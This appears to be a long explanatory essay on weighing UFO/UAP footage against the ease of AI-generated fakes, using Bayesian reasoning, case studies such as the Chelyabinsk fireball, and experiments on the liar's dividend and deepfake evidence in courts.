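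Believers' best argument is that the government holds information it has not published, and that the clips might look very different with the range, the camera's angles and the aircraft's movements restored. The researchers who favour birds as the explanation agree that the missing data is a serious problem. Haqq-Misra told Hanks (2026), in *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos*, that "most of the useful quantities are redacted", and Kopparapu called range perhaps the most important of them. Both sit on a council that advises the US government on UAP science and hope to influence what future releases contain.

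According to AARO's *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative*, the black boxes protect military operations, aircraft, sensor capabilities, witnesses and sensitive sites, and none of them conceals the discovery of UAP. Outsiders can't check that statement. But a camera's field of view and its ability to measure range are sensor capabilities, so the military would have the same reason to hide them whether the object was a bird or a spacecraft. The redactions are therefore almost no evidence of what the objects were.

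Publishing the hidden readings would probably settle some cases, as it did for Go Fast, but not all. AARO's investigators can see classified material, but according to the office's annual report for fiscal year 2025, a lack of timely and usable sensor data still limits how many cases they can resolve. In some cases, nobody may have measured the range to the object. A camera that only receives light doesn't record range, and the PR135 crew's report doesn't mention a range measurement.

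The sceptical investigator Mick West wrote of a set of 46 released videos that "none of them are amazing" and suggested that the Pentagon may have nothing better. A writer for The Debrief, who has followed the subject for decades and wants better data, agrees that the examples so far establish nothing extraordinary about the objects. West's suggestion goes further than the evidence, because the public cannot know what the Pentagon has withheld.

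The eighth release added a different kind of record. *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (David, 2026) reproduces a slide from AARO's preliminary analysis of a 2023 radar event over the western United States, which AARO still lists as unresolved. Radar can measure an object's distance by timing an echo, so a radar track of the same object at the same moment as a video could supply the distance, which is missing from all 112 videos.

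## Why several independent records count for more than one

A radar track of an object that someone also filmed would give the object's distance and provide a second record of the same event. The likelihood ratios of independent records multiply. Suppose the prior odds of an alien landing are 1 to 1 billion, as in the worked example, and each convincing recording has a likelihood ratio of 5,000, as it might have had before fakes became easy to make. One recording raises the odds to 1 to 200,000, two raise them to 1 to 40, and three raise them to 125 to 1 in favour.

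If each recording has a ratio of only 50, the example's figure for today, three recordings raise the odds to 1 to 8,000, five raise them to about 1 to 3, and six raise them to about 16 to 1 in favour. In this example, easily made fakes double the number of recordings needed, but enough recordings can still make the claim probable.

The multiplication is valid only if the recordings are independent, which means that one false recording does not make another more likely, and neither does one genuine recording of a real landing. The second condition matters less, because a real landing already has a 0.5 chance of producing each recording, so dropping that condition could at most double each ratio.

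### Ten clips from one faker

When recordings may be connected, an investigator has to ask how much each one adds to those already in hand. The ratio for a second recording is

P(second recording if the event happened, given the first) / P(second recording if it did not, given the first)

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone fakes a saucer landing and posts ten clips of it from ten accounts. Once the faker has made the first clip, the other nine take almost no extra effort, so the chance of all ten appearing without a landing is still about 1 in 100. Together they multiply the odds of a landing by at most 50, the same as one clip. Someone who treated the clips as independent would multiply the odds by 50^10, or about 10^17, and conclude that aliens had almost certainly landed.

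More generally, let c be the chance that a single cause would produce the whole set of records if the event had not happened. The set can't multiply the odds of the event by more than 1/c, however many records it contains. Suppose the odds of a landing start at 1 to a billion, and a group of friends with several phones would stage the whole set in 1 case out of a million. Even a hundred recordings then can't raise the odds above 1 to 1,000. Collecting more clips of the same kind may not lower c, but an investigator can lower it by finding records that differ in the following ways.

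| Records from different... | Make it less likely that... |
|---|---|
| People | One hoaxer, or one group of friends, made them all |
| Devices | One faulty or tampered camera produced the same error each time |
| Places | A small model or an insect near one lens passed for a large, distant craft |
| Custody | One person had the chance to alter every file |
| Kinds of sensor | One trick of the light fooled every instrument |

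Paul Trent took his two photographs with the same camera in the same farmyard, so together they were only slightly stronger evidence than one. The MH370 clips seemed to come from two kinds of sensor, but one animator could have made both from a single 3D scene.

Recordings from different people and phones protect against a hoaxer but not against an honest mistake. If hundreds of strangers film the same balloon and mistake it for an alien craft, their clips may all be authentic even though the captions are wrong. A different kind of sensor helps because radar, for example, would show the supposed craft drifting at the speed of the wind.

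### Several angles on a scene that never happened

People often treat clips from several angles as proof, because a hoaxer once had to build a physical model or a full 3D scene to make them agree. A video generator given the same prompt twice produces two different scenes. Even models designed to show one scene from several cameras can produce views that don't match. *Momentum* (2026), which describes a model built on one trained with driving footage, notes that objects can appear twice or vanish between viewpoints when groups of cameras are simulated separately.

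Researchers have found several ways around this problem. *UniView* (2026) first generates still views of a video's opening moment from other camera positions. It then turns each still into a fixed-camera video, using the original clip to guide the motion.

*SyncVid* (Zanjani, Karnewar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that controls the random noise a generator turns into a picture. The software reconstructs a moving scene from one video as a cloud of small coloured blobs in three dimensions, gives each blob its own random numbers, and projects those numbers into each new camera. Two views of the same piece of roof therefore start from the same noise, and the generator tends to turn both into the same roof. In blind comparisons, people preferred the results to those of one rival method 78% of the time, against 7% for the rival, and to those of another 47% of the time, against 22%. The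 rest were ties. The clips last five seconds at 480p, a low resolution but a normal one for a phone clip that people have forwarded several times.

*AnyView* (Van Hoorick, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes one video and shows the scene from any chosen position, in about ten seconds of computing. The new views are plausible rather than accurate. In one test, a car never appeared in the original frame, and only the reflection of its headlights showed on the road. The model put a car in the new view, moving along the right path but with the wrong appearance. A hoaxer who invents a second angle on a real street has the same problem with the far side of every house, unless photographs from that side are available.

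In *Orbia*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of 27 models, checking whether the frames of a generated video could all show the same solid world. Their software estimates the depth of each surface and checks whether the estimates match across frames. It also builds a 3D model from 64 frames and tests how well that model predicts 16 others. Cosmos3-Super scored highest, with 74.55 out of 100. The eight general video generators averaged about 70, compared with 60 for the 19 models designed for exploring virtual worlds.

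The general generators were much worse at moving the camera where the researchers asked, averaging 32 against 57. That matters for a hoaxer who needs a second view from a particular window across the street. Orbia tests one moving camera rather than two separate clips of an event, so it only indirectly measures how well a faker could make a matching pair.

An AI agent that builds the scene in 3D software avoids the difficulties of faking a matching second angle. Suppose a real landing has a 0.5 chance of producing a good second angle. If only 1 in 1,000 fakers who post one clip can add a matching one, a second angle is 500 times as likely when the landing is real, which is a likelihood ratio of 500. If 1 in 10 can, the ratio is 5, and if half can, it is 1 and the second angle adds nothing. For anonymous clips, the ratio is probably moving towards the lower end of that range. A contradiction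 between the two angles, in the shape of the craft or the direction of the shadows, still counts heavily against them.

### How scientists settled the Chelyabinsk explosion

On the morning of 15 February 2013, a fireball crossed the sky over Russia's Chelyabinsk region and exploded. The shock wave damaged more than 3,500 buildings in the city of Chelyabinsk alone and injured about 1,500 people across the region, according to Scientific American's *Chelyabinsk Eyewitnesses Help Scientists Resolve Meteor Mysteries*. It was the largest such explosion since the one that flattened forest at Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908. The event is well established because many unconnected people and instruments recorded it.

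Dashboard cameras, security cameras and phones caught the Chelyabinsk fireball from dozens of places. A single video gives only the direction to an object, as in the military clips, but lines of sight from two known places cross at the object. *A preliminary reconstruction of the orbit of the Chelyabinsk Meteoroid* (2013) used cameras in a Chelyabinsk square and the nearby town of Korkino to work out the path. The method came from a blog post published the day after the explosion.

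*Chelyabinsk Airburst, Damage Assessment, Meteorite Recovery and Characterization* (Popova, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2013) is the fullest account and used calibrated footage. The object was roughly 20 metres across. It first appeared on video at a height of 97 kilometres, moving at about 19 kilometres a second, and was brightest at a height of about 30 kilometres.

Infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear, supplied a second kind of record. Twenty stations in the worldwide infrasound network that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty picked up the explosion, the farthest of them 15,000 kilometres away in Antarctica (CTBTO, 2013). The direction of the sound changed as the object moved, which ruled out a bomb or a mining blast at a fixed spot. The stations send their data to Vienna in near real time, and member states receive copies, so no single person could have altered every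 copy afterwards. Seismic stations in Kazakhstan also registered the event.

Different instruments gave similar estimates of the explosion's energy. Infrasound recorded in Russia and Kazakhstan gave the equivalent of about 570,000 tonnes of TNT, and the flash recorded by satellites gave about 590,000. Popova and colleagues warn that each figure could be wrong by a factor of two, because nobody had calibrated the methods for so large an explosion at such a height. But infrasound sensors and satellite light sensors work on different principles, so an error in one would not make the other wrong in the same way.

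Members of the team also visited 50 villages to map the broken windows. The damage reached farthest to either side of the fireball's path, as expected from the shock wave of a fast-moving object. Under the path, people found meteorites and a 7-by-8-metre hole in the ice of Lake Chebarkul. Searchers later raised a large rock from the lake bed, as The Conversation's *Secrets revealed of dash cam meteorite that rocked Russia* describes. Laboratories settled what the object was, which no video could have done, by identifying the fragments as a known type of stony meteorite that had been exposed to cosmic rays for about 1.2 million years.

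| Record | What it added | Could a video generator supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dashcam and security videos | Path, speed and brightness | Yes, one clip at a time |
| Infrasound from 20 stations | Energy, time and a moving source | No |
| Seismic signals | A separate record of the shock | No |
| Satellite light sensors | A second estimate of the energy | No |
| Broken windows in 50 villages | The shape of the shock wave | Pictures of damage, but not the damage |
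| Meteorites | What the object was | No |

An image generator could also draw a convincing infrasound chart, but an investigator would request the data from the network instead of relying on the picture. The hoaxer would then have to alter archives in many countries.

The evidence for the Chelyabinsk explosion was far more than the claim needed. If an explosion of that size happens about once a century, the odds of one on any given day are about 1 to 36,500. Three independent recordings that each multiply the odds by 50 would make them better than even. The starting odds for an alien landing are about 27,000 times lower, but similar kinds of records would support the claim.

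Researchers still combine public videos with data from other instruments in this way. *Multi-Sensor Trajectory Reconstruction of the 24 April 2025 Alaska Fireball* (2026) computes the fireball's path from two security cameras and two dashcams. To calibrate one dashcam video, the researchers took reference photographs from a tripod in the turning lane where the car had stopped. They then compared the computed path point by point with one derived separately from seismic and infrasound data.

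### Instruments built to watch for UAP

In September 2023, an independent panel appointed by NASA and led by the astrophysicist David Spergel found no reason to conclude that existing UAP reports had an extraterrestrial source. The panel said that poorly calibrated sensors, a lack of multiple measurements and missing details about the instruments were holding back research, and it called for better data. Calibrating a camera includes working out which direction each pixel points.

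The Galileo Project, which Loeb co-founded in 2021, has built observatories for this purpose. Its first array of infrared cameras logged about 500,000 objects during testing, mostly aircraft, birds, insects and leaves, according to *The New Science of Unidentified Aerospace-Undersea Phenomena (UAP)* (2025). The project now has three sites around Las Vegas, each with eight infrared cameras that cover almost the whole sky. Two of the sites are 2 kilometres apart, and the third is about 10 kilometres from both.

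The separation matters because small errors in direction become large errors in distance. For a distant object, the error is roughly

R² × σ / b

where R is the distance, σ is the error in direction (in radians) and b is the separation of the cameras. A typical Galileo camera has a σ of 0.0047, about a quarter of a degree. For an object 20 kilometres away, that gives an error of about 190 metres with cameras 10 kilometres apart, and about 940 metres with cameras 2 kilometres apart.

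Loeb, Delacroix and colleagues (2026), in *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera*, tested the camera system on aircraft, which broadcast their positions. For 99% of the 593 aircraft that all three sites located, the calculated distance was within 5% of the true one. With only two sites, the figure fell to 83%. A third site also helps catch false matches, in which two cameras follow different objects and the software places an imaginary object where their lines of sight cross.

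The tests also showed how easily ordinary aircraft can seem extraordinary. When Loeb and colleagues calculated acceleration from unsmoothed positions, the typical error was about 5,100 metres per second squared, more than 500 times the acceleration of gravity, although the airliners were flying almost steadily. One airliner travelling at 267 metres per second appeared to exceed the speed of sound because the set of cameras tracking it had changed.

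In the week of 24 to 30 May 2026, the three sites followed 365 objects well enough to calculate their movements reliably. Of these, 284 were known aircraft, 17 were unidentified but flew like aircraft, and 64 were small clouds. None showed extreme speed or acceleration. This is weak evidence about rare visitors, since it covers one week over one city. The cameras also miss small objects, and an aircraft 10 kilometres away needs a wingspan of about 25 metres to have an even chance of being identified.

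UAPx, a research group that includes Szydagis, has taken portable equipment to an alleged UFO hotspot. One of its instruments, a detector for showers of cosmic particles, picked up ionising radiation from an ambiguous source, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026). An ambiguous reading from one instrument has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if nobody can explain it.

### A standard for announcing a discovery

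Astronomers who search for alien civilisations have written down what they would want before announcing one. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June, replaces a version from 2010. It is voluntary, and it asks for:

- independent observations, ideally by several facilities and more than one organisation, using different instruments and methods
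- a peer-reviewed report that includes the underlying data and the analysis
- copies of the data in at least two archives in different places, in a form that lets other scientists repeat the work
- protection of the evidence, including tamper-proof records

These requirements closely match the conditions for independence. A second telescope elsewhere guards against local interference, which astronomers have mistaken for a signal before. In Cooper (2026), *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, Michael Garrett, the astrophysicist who chairs the academy's committee on the search, recalls the candidate signal BLC-1. News of it reached *The Guardian* before the scientific paper appeared, and it turned out to be radio interference from Earth.

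The requirements would also make a deepfake much harder to pass off as a discovery, although the declaration doesn't mention deepfakes. Garrett raises that concern in the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) press release, referring to "an era of deepfakes, automated misinformation, and instant global connectivity". The release also says that the update involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 350 people were invited to comment on the August 2025 draft and that the main form received 30 responses.

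The declaration excludes UAP in the Earth's atmosphere. Cooper reports that most of the committee opposed covering them because they thought the claims were not scientifically rigorous, while Loeb and some others wanted them included. Garrett decided to include only phenomena more than 100 kilometres above the ground, which would cover an alien probe elsewhere in the solar system but not a disc over a reservoir. He suggests that the protocols could apply closer to home if UAP research became properly scientific.

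Applying them would be harder for UAP than for most astronomical signals. A radio signal from a star may still be detectable when a second observatory looks, but an object that crosses the sky in ten seconds is gone before anyone can call another observer. Other instruments must already be running, as the infrasound stations were in 2013.

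## How awareness of fakes affects belief in genuine recordings

An honest witness to something odd in the sky may have only one genuine recording, because often no other instrument is running. Viewers know that software could have made it. Experiments since 2021 have measured how much this knowledge lowers belief in real material. Most of the effects are small, and a few conflict. The largest appeared when the person shown in a video claimed it was fake.

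### Denials and sincere doubts

The term "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes*, by the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019). They pointed out that some of the most dangerous lies are denials. Someone caught on a genuine video can call it a deepfake, and people who know that convincing fakes exist will find the excuse more plausible. This benefit to liars should therefore grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. They also described a riskier tactic, in which the accused person produces a fake recording that seems to contradict the accusation.

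Viewers with nothing to gain can doubt a genuine recording in good faith and without prompting, unlike a liar who dismisses one he knows is genuine. A commentary from Poynter (2026), an American journalism organisation, describes a video that surfaced days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. It showed an earlier encounter between him and federal officers, and many commenters insisted that AI had made it. When Donald Trump posted a photograph of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists hesitated over it, partly because earlier posts had contained images altered with AI.

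A denial is weaker evidence that a video is fake when people caught by genuine videos often make the same claim. Suppose that 95% of people shown in a fake video call it fake, and that 10% of people caught by a genuine video do too. A denial then multiplies the odds that the video is fake by 9.5. If 60% of people caught by genuine videos start calling them fake, the factor falls to about 1.6. The benefit that liars get from public awareness of fakes should therefore shrink as more of them try to use it, provided that the public notices. This would also hurt people shown in fake videos, because their honest denials would carry no more weight than false ones.

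### Politicians who call real scandals fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the largest test of the liar's dividend, in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real embarrassing statement by one of four former politicians. Some then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician claimed that the story or video was fake. In one version, the politician said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. In most of the experiments, a comparison group saw no reply.

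After a written story, both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a false denial. After a video, only one of the four tests found a significant gain. It used the version that blamed opponents, in an experiment held just after the November 2022 elections. The researchers suggest that stronger partisan feeling at the time or greater familiarity with deepfakes may explain the result. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment.

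The false denials did not consistently make people doubt the scandal and generally did not lower trust in the media. Some participants seem to have forgiven the politician without concluding that the story was false.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that video resists false denials. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, mostly German students, genuine footage of an American state politician slurring words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement calling the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

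Participants were also more suspicious of the video after the deepfake claim than after the apology. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant undecided, their average suspicion that someone had manipulated it was 5.21 after the claim and 4.09 after the apology for one politician, and 4.12 and 3.32 for the other. But this suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest probably comes from comparing the claim with an apology, which admits to being drunk at work and would damage a politician's rating even if nobody had heard of deepfakes.

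The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno compared denying a video with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues did not test silence. Grohmann's German participants also didn't know the politicians, whereas viewers in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. The German result is the better guide to how people judge an unfamiliar clip of a stranger, though it comes from one small sample. It probably overstates how much a politician would gain by calling a video fake instead of saying nothing.

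### Warnings, labels and earlier fakes

People can sincerely doubt a genuine recording even when nobody has falsely called it fake. Before generative AI became widely available, researchers found that general warnings about false news can make people suspicious of true news too. In some of those studies, people became better at telling the two apart only because their belief in false stories fell more than their belief in true ones. An early experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) suggested that deepfakes may lower trust in news by leaving viewers uncertain, even when the videos don't deceive them.

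In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a warning about generative AI on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how to make a fake article and picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another learned how to make AI art, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then judged eight news items, four genuine and four made with AI.

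The video about disinformation multiplied the odds that a participant would call an item fake by 1.16, which would raise a 50% rate to about 54%. It did so for both genuine and false items, and people became no better at telling them apart. Most people who watched it said it scared them and that they didn't know "what to believe anymore". The art video had no significant effect.

The evidence for even this small shift is fairly weak. The main analysis treated about 7,200 ratings as independent although each person gave eight, and a separate measure of each participant's bias showed no significant difference between the groups. Awareness of the technology also doesn't always go with greater suspicion, since the odds of calling news fake were 1.33 times as high among participants who had not previously been familiar with generative AI as among those who had.

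Still, a small increase in general suspicion can do more harm than good when most clips are real. Suppose that viewers accept 72% of real clips and 34% of generated ones, roughly as RA-Bench's reviewers did, and that a warning has the effect Tulin and colleagues measured. Viewers would then reject about three more of every 100 clips, real or generated. In a feed with 900 real clips and 100 generated ones, they would reject about 28 more real clips and only about 3 more generated ones.

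Training can avoid this trade-off. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans, including written tips, pictures of typical faults and practice with feedback. The lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without lowering trust in real images. The Canadian result may have differed because the video in that study gave no advice on spotting fakes. But lessons about visible faults go out of date as generators improve, and they offer little help in judging footage of a distant light.

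Seeing fakes might also affect how people judge real videos they watch later. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara et al., 2026), presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI, reports an experiment with 100 people. One group first watched AI-generated videos, clearly disclosed as such, while the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched only human-made videos. The group that had started with AI videos doubted the authenticity of the later videos more, and felt less confident in its judgements and less socially connected.

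This experiment is the closest to everyday scrolling, and it suggests that accurate labels don't prevent the doubt. But it had only 50 people in each group. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.56 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary between people. Significant results from samples this small often shrink when other researchers repeat the work with more people.

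*Implied Authenticity Effect?* found that labelling some AI images raised belief in unlabelled images. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with genuine photographs and half with AI images. For two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057 standard deviations, perhaps because people assumed that a platform would have labelled any fake.

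The two experiments can both be right because they made different comparisons. Wolf and colleagues' comparison group began with no AI videos, so their experiment measured how disclosed fakes affect belief in real clips. The German comparison group saw the same AI images as everyone else, but without labels, so that experiment measured the effect of labelling fakes that people would see anyway. A feed full of labelled fakes could therefore make people trust a real clip less than a feed without fakes would, but slightly more than a feed full of unlabelled fakes would.

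The table puts the measured effects on one scale. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations means the average person in the affected group scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group. The figures for Grohmann and colleagues and for Tulin and colleagues are approximate conversions.

| Experiment | What shifted | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, written scandals | Support for a politician who cried fake, compared with silence | 0.17 to 0.21 higher |
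| Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, video scandals | The same | Not significant in three tests, 0.14 higher in one |
| Grohmann and colleagues | Suspicion of a genuine video after a false denial, compared with an apology | About 0.7 higher |
| Tulin and colleagues | Tendency to call news fake after a warning | About 0.08 higher |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Belief in unlabelled images when others carry labels | 0.06 higher |

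Claiming that a particular clip is fake seems to shift belief far more than general awareness of deepfakes does. The experiments measured reactions within minutes, so they can't show whether years of seeing fakes would cause a larger change.

### Fakes and accusations of fakery in court

Courts have to deal with both fake recordings and false claims that genuine ones are fake. In September 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, dismissed a lawsuit and recommended penalties for the plaintiffs because they had submitted a deepfake of a witness testifying. The case was among the first known in which someone deliberately used a deepfake in court, according to CU Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025).

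Sandra Ristovska, who directs the Visual Evidence Lab, worries about lawyers who call real footage fake, a tactic she calls the "deepfake defense". In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash in a Tesla that was using its self-driving feature, the company's lawyers tried to have a video dismissed as a deepfake. They failed, but Ristovska fears that jurors will give authentic footage little weight if such claims become common.

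In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 901 requires a party offering a video to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. Testimony from the person who filmed it can be enough, and the jury then decides how much weight to give the video. In 2025 the committee that advises on these rules considered a draft rule on deepfakes. An opponent would first have to present evidence of fabrication, and the party offering the video would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee held this draft in reserve. It released a separate proposal, Rule 707, for public comment until February 2026. That rule covers the reliability of machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, so it would matter more for a deepfake detector's score than for a disputed phone video.

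If the person who filmed the event can't testify, the decision may rest on how the picture looks. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested how well people and AI models can tell real photographs from synthetic ones, using the kinds of pictures that appear in small civil disputes, such as spoiled food, dented cars and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators to make 1,200 synthetic counterparts. 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 images, half of them real.

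The participants judged 35.8% of the real photographs to be fake and 34.6% of the fakes to be real. A verdict of "real" or "fake" therefore multiplied the odds that it was correct by only about 1.8 or 1.9, similar to a viewer's verdict on a video. They did worst on receipts, rejecting 51.3% of the genuine ones. The fastest fifth of the answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longest on the images they couldn't decide about.

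Four AI models (GPT-5.1, two versions of Gemini 3 and Qwen3-VL) made a different kind of error. None of them labelled any of the 200 real photographs synthetic, but on average they detected only 44% of the fakes, and 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose images were hardest to detect. A verdict of "fake" from one of these models was therefore strong evidence against a photograph. Even if their true rate of false alarms were 1.5%, about the highest rate consistent with that result, the verdict would multiply the odds of a fake by about 29. A verdict of "real" would multiply the odds that a photograph was genuine by only about 1.8, and by 1.06 if the alternative was a fake from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

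These models would not have rejected any genuine photograph, but they would have accepted most forgeries. The result may not carry over to video, since Gemini 3.1 Pro often failed to recognise real clips in RA-Bench. Tan and colleagues found that people and models mostly made different mistakes, and recommend combining trained human reviewers with AI screening and provenance records.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines the same problem at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The court's 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli relied partly on social media videos. Dashti calls an objection that a digital item *may* be AI-generated or altered "synthetic doubt". The objection takes one sentence to make, but answering it may require the original file, the device, platform records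 and an expert, which many local journalists and defence teams can't afford.

Dashti proposes a procedure in three stages:

1. The party offering the recording explains where it came from and how people have stored it, in as much detail as its importance to the case warrants.
2. The objector gives a concrete reason for suspicion, such as an inconsistent provenance record or a watermark from an AI generator. Saying that videos can be deepfaked is not enough, and neither is a missing credential.
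3. The judges then order whatever checks seem proportionate, and may give the recording less weight or exclude it.

One objection is that the second stage could shift the burden of proof onto the accused, which the court's statute forbids. Dashti replies that the accused would have to give a reason for the challenge but not prove the recording fake, and that failing to give a reason would not settle whether the recording was authentic. The prosecution would face the same rule when it challenged defence evidence. The reply is convincing only if the accused has access to the original file, and Dashti adds that judges should not reject an objection as vague when the other side holds the material needed to make it specific. The procedure is still a proposal. Dashti illustrates it with scenarios because the court's judges had not yet ruled on a deepfake objection.

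### A genuine film of something strange

Someone who films a strange light usually isn't accusing anyone, so the people in the video have no reason to call it fake. The liar's dividend in its strict sense would matter mainly if the footage were inconvenient for someone, for example if officials recognised a military test aircraft in it and suggested that AI had made the video. Defenders of an extraordinary claim can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. When the photographer's raw files exposed the MH370 clips as a hoax, some believers called the files forgeries.

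The person who made the film is more likely to face sincere doubt. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* often mistook real scenery for AI, and a film of a light over a field gives people just as little to judge. If the first confident comment calls the film AI, it could also have a large effect, because later viewers may repeat the claim without checking. Chesney and Citron describe information cascades, in which people stop relying on their own information and pass on what they assume others have established. The experiment by Grohmann and colleagues suggests that a direct claim of fakery can make people suspicious of an unfamiliar clip, though in that experiment the claim came from the person in the video, not from a stranger.

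None of these experiments were designed to measure belief in UFO footage, so applying them to it is an inference. The politicians' remarks and the damaged goods were ordinary things that people readily accept on video, whereas most people would already doubt a video of an alien landing. If a general warning about AI divides the odds of acceptance by 1.16, as it did for Canadian news readers, a viewer's estimate of the chance that the alien clip is real would fall from 2% to 1.7%. For a plausible clip of a bright meteor, the estimate would fall from 50% to 46%. The effect in percentage points is largest where people are undecided.

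In a simple, direct test, researchers could show one group labelled AI clips of flying saucers and another group ordinary videos, then ask both whether genuine films of meteors, balloons and rocket launches are real. A third group could see the same AI clips without labels, which would separate the effect of seeing fakes from the effect of labelling them.

Dashti's second stage would also be a sensible rule for arguments about a strange clip outside court. A Bayesian estimate of whether the clip is genuine already includes how often convincing false recordings appear, including AI-generated ones. A critic who says only that the clip could be AI has therefore added no new evidence, and anyone who lowers the odds again for that reason is counting the same doubt twice. Pointing out a wrong shadow, an older copy or a mismatch with the witness's phone does add evidence. The rule can't make an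 anonymous clip convincing, because its odds start low to reflect how easily someone could have faked it. It does protect a named witness who has handed over the original file and the phone, since critics would have to say what is wrong with the file or the phone.

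## Whether images were ever decisive on their own

A named witness with an original file can persuade people when an anonymous account with the same picture can't, so some of a recording's persuasiveness must come from outside the picture. Philosophers have disagreed since 2020 about how much. If images used to settle disputes by themselves, easily made fakes have removed something people depended on. But if viewers were always relying on whoever vouched for an image, they still can.

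An imaginary clip can test each view. Suppose twenty seconds of footage show a figure that is plainly not human stepping out of a landed craft. In one version, an anonymous account sends the clip to a newspaper and answers no questions. In the other, an observatory publishes the same clip on its website, says that a security camera beside the dome recorded it, and gives investigators the original file.

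### Recordings as a check on witnesses

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts with testimony, which gives people knowledge through what others tell them. Testimony mostly works because someone who keeps spreading falsehoods gets a reputation as a liar or a fool. Rini argues that recordings support this system.

One use of recordings is to correct a false account afterwards. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. In 1974 he handed over a tape from his office on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

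The other, which Rini considers more important, works even if nobody made a recording. People who know that a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it accurately. In 2017 Donald Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey, and hinted that tapes might contradict Comey's account of their conversations. A month later Trump admitted he had none. Many observers then found Comey more credible, since an FBI director would have known about Nixon's tapes and had good reason to be accurate in case a recording emerged.

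Rini limits this effect to public events, where people can expect phones and security cameras. The effect therefore gives little support to a report of an alien on an empty road, where the witness may have the only camera. An observatory has several employees and cameras, so anyone there who invented a landing would risk being exposed by a colleague's footage.

Rini expects deepfakes to weaken both effects by changing how people treat recordings. Rini once learned from a photograph of a Greek temple in Sicily that a painter had altered the view. The photograph could correct the painting because a painting depends on its maker's choices in a way that a photograph doesn't. After enough public disputes over whether a tape is real, which Rini calls "backstop crises", people might treat videos like paintings and trust them only as much as they trust their makers. A video would then be another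 piece of testimony and could no longer be used to check other testimony. The imaginary clip would amount to an anonymous claim in one case and an observatory's claim in the other.

One objection is that Photoshop did not destroy testimony. Rini replies that people who doubted a photograph could still fall back on video, or challenge a witness to produce more footage. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, saying that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which settled the matter because nobody could have faked them that quickly. In an interview for Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini said "we're falling down one ledge at a time" and doubted that there was anything left to fall back on after video. The article suggested 3D video as a possible replacement, but software can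 already invent a second view of a scene.

### A video as a signal

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. He draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals, which Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) set out in detail in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*. A signal R carries the information that S is true if R is more probable when S is true than when S is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how much information the signal carries. In the earlier worked example, cheap generators cut the likelihood ratio of a convincing recording from 5,000 to 50, which is the kind of loss Fallis describes.

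Atencia-Linares and Artiga illustrate the loss with a video of a politician committing a crime. They suppose that such a video once had a 0.9 probability of being true and that deepfakes lower this to 0.5. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so the likelihood ratio falls to a ninth of its earlier value. If the odds of the crime were 1:99 before anyone saw the video, the ratio drops from 891 to 99, which is still strong evidence.

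How much a viewer learns from a clip also depends on which sources the viewer can tell apart. Someone who sees the alien clip in a repost, without knowing who published it, learns no more from it than from an anonymous clip, even if the observatory released it.

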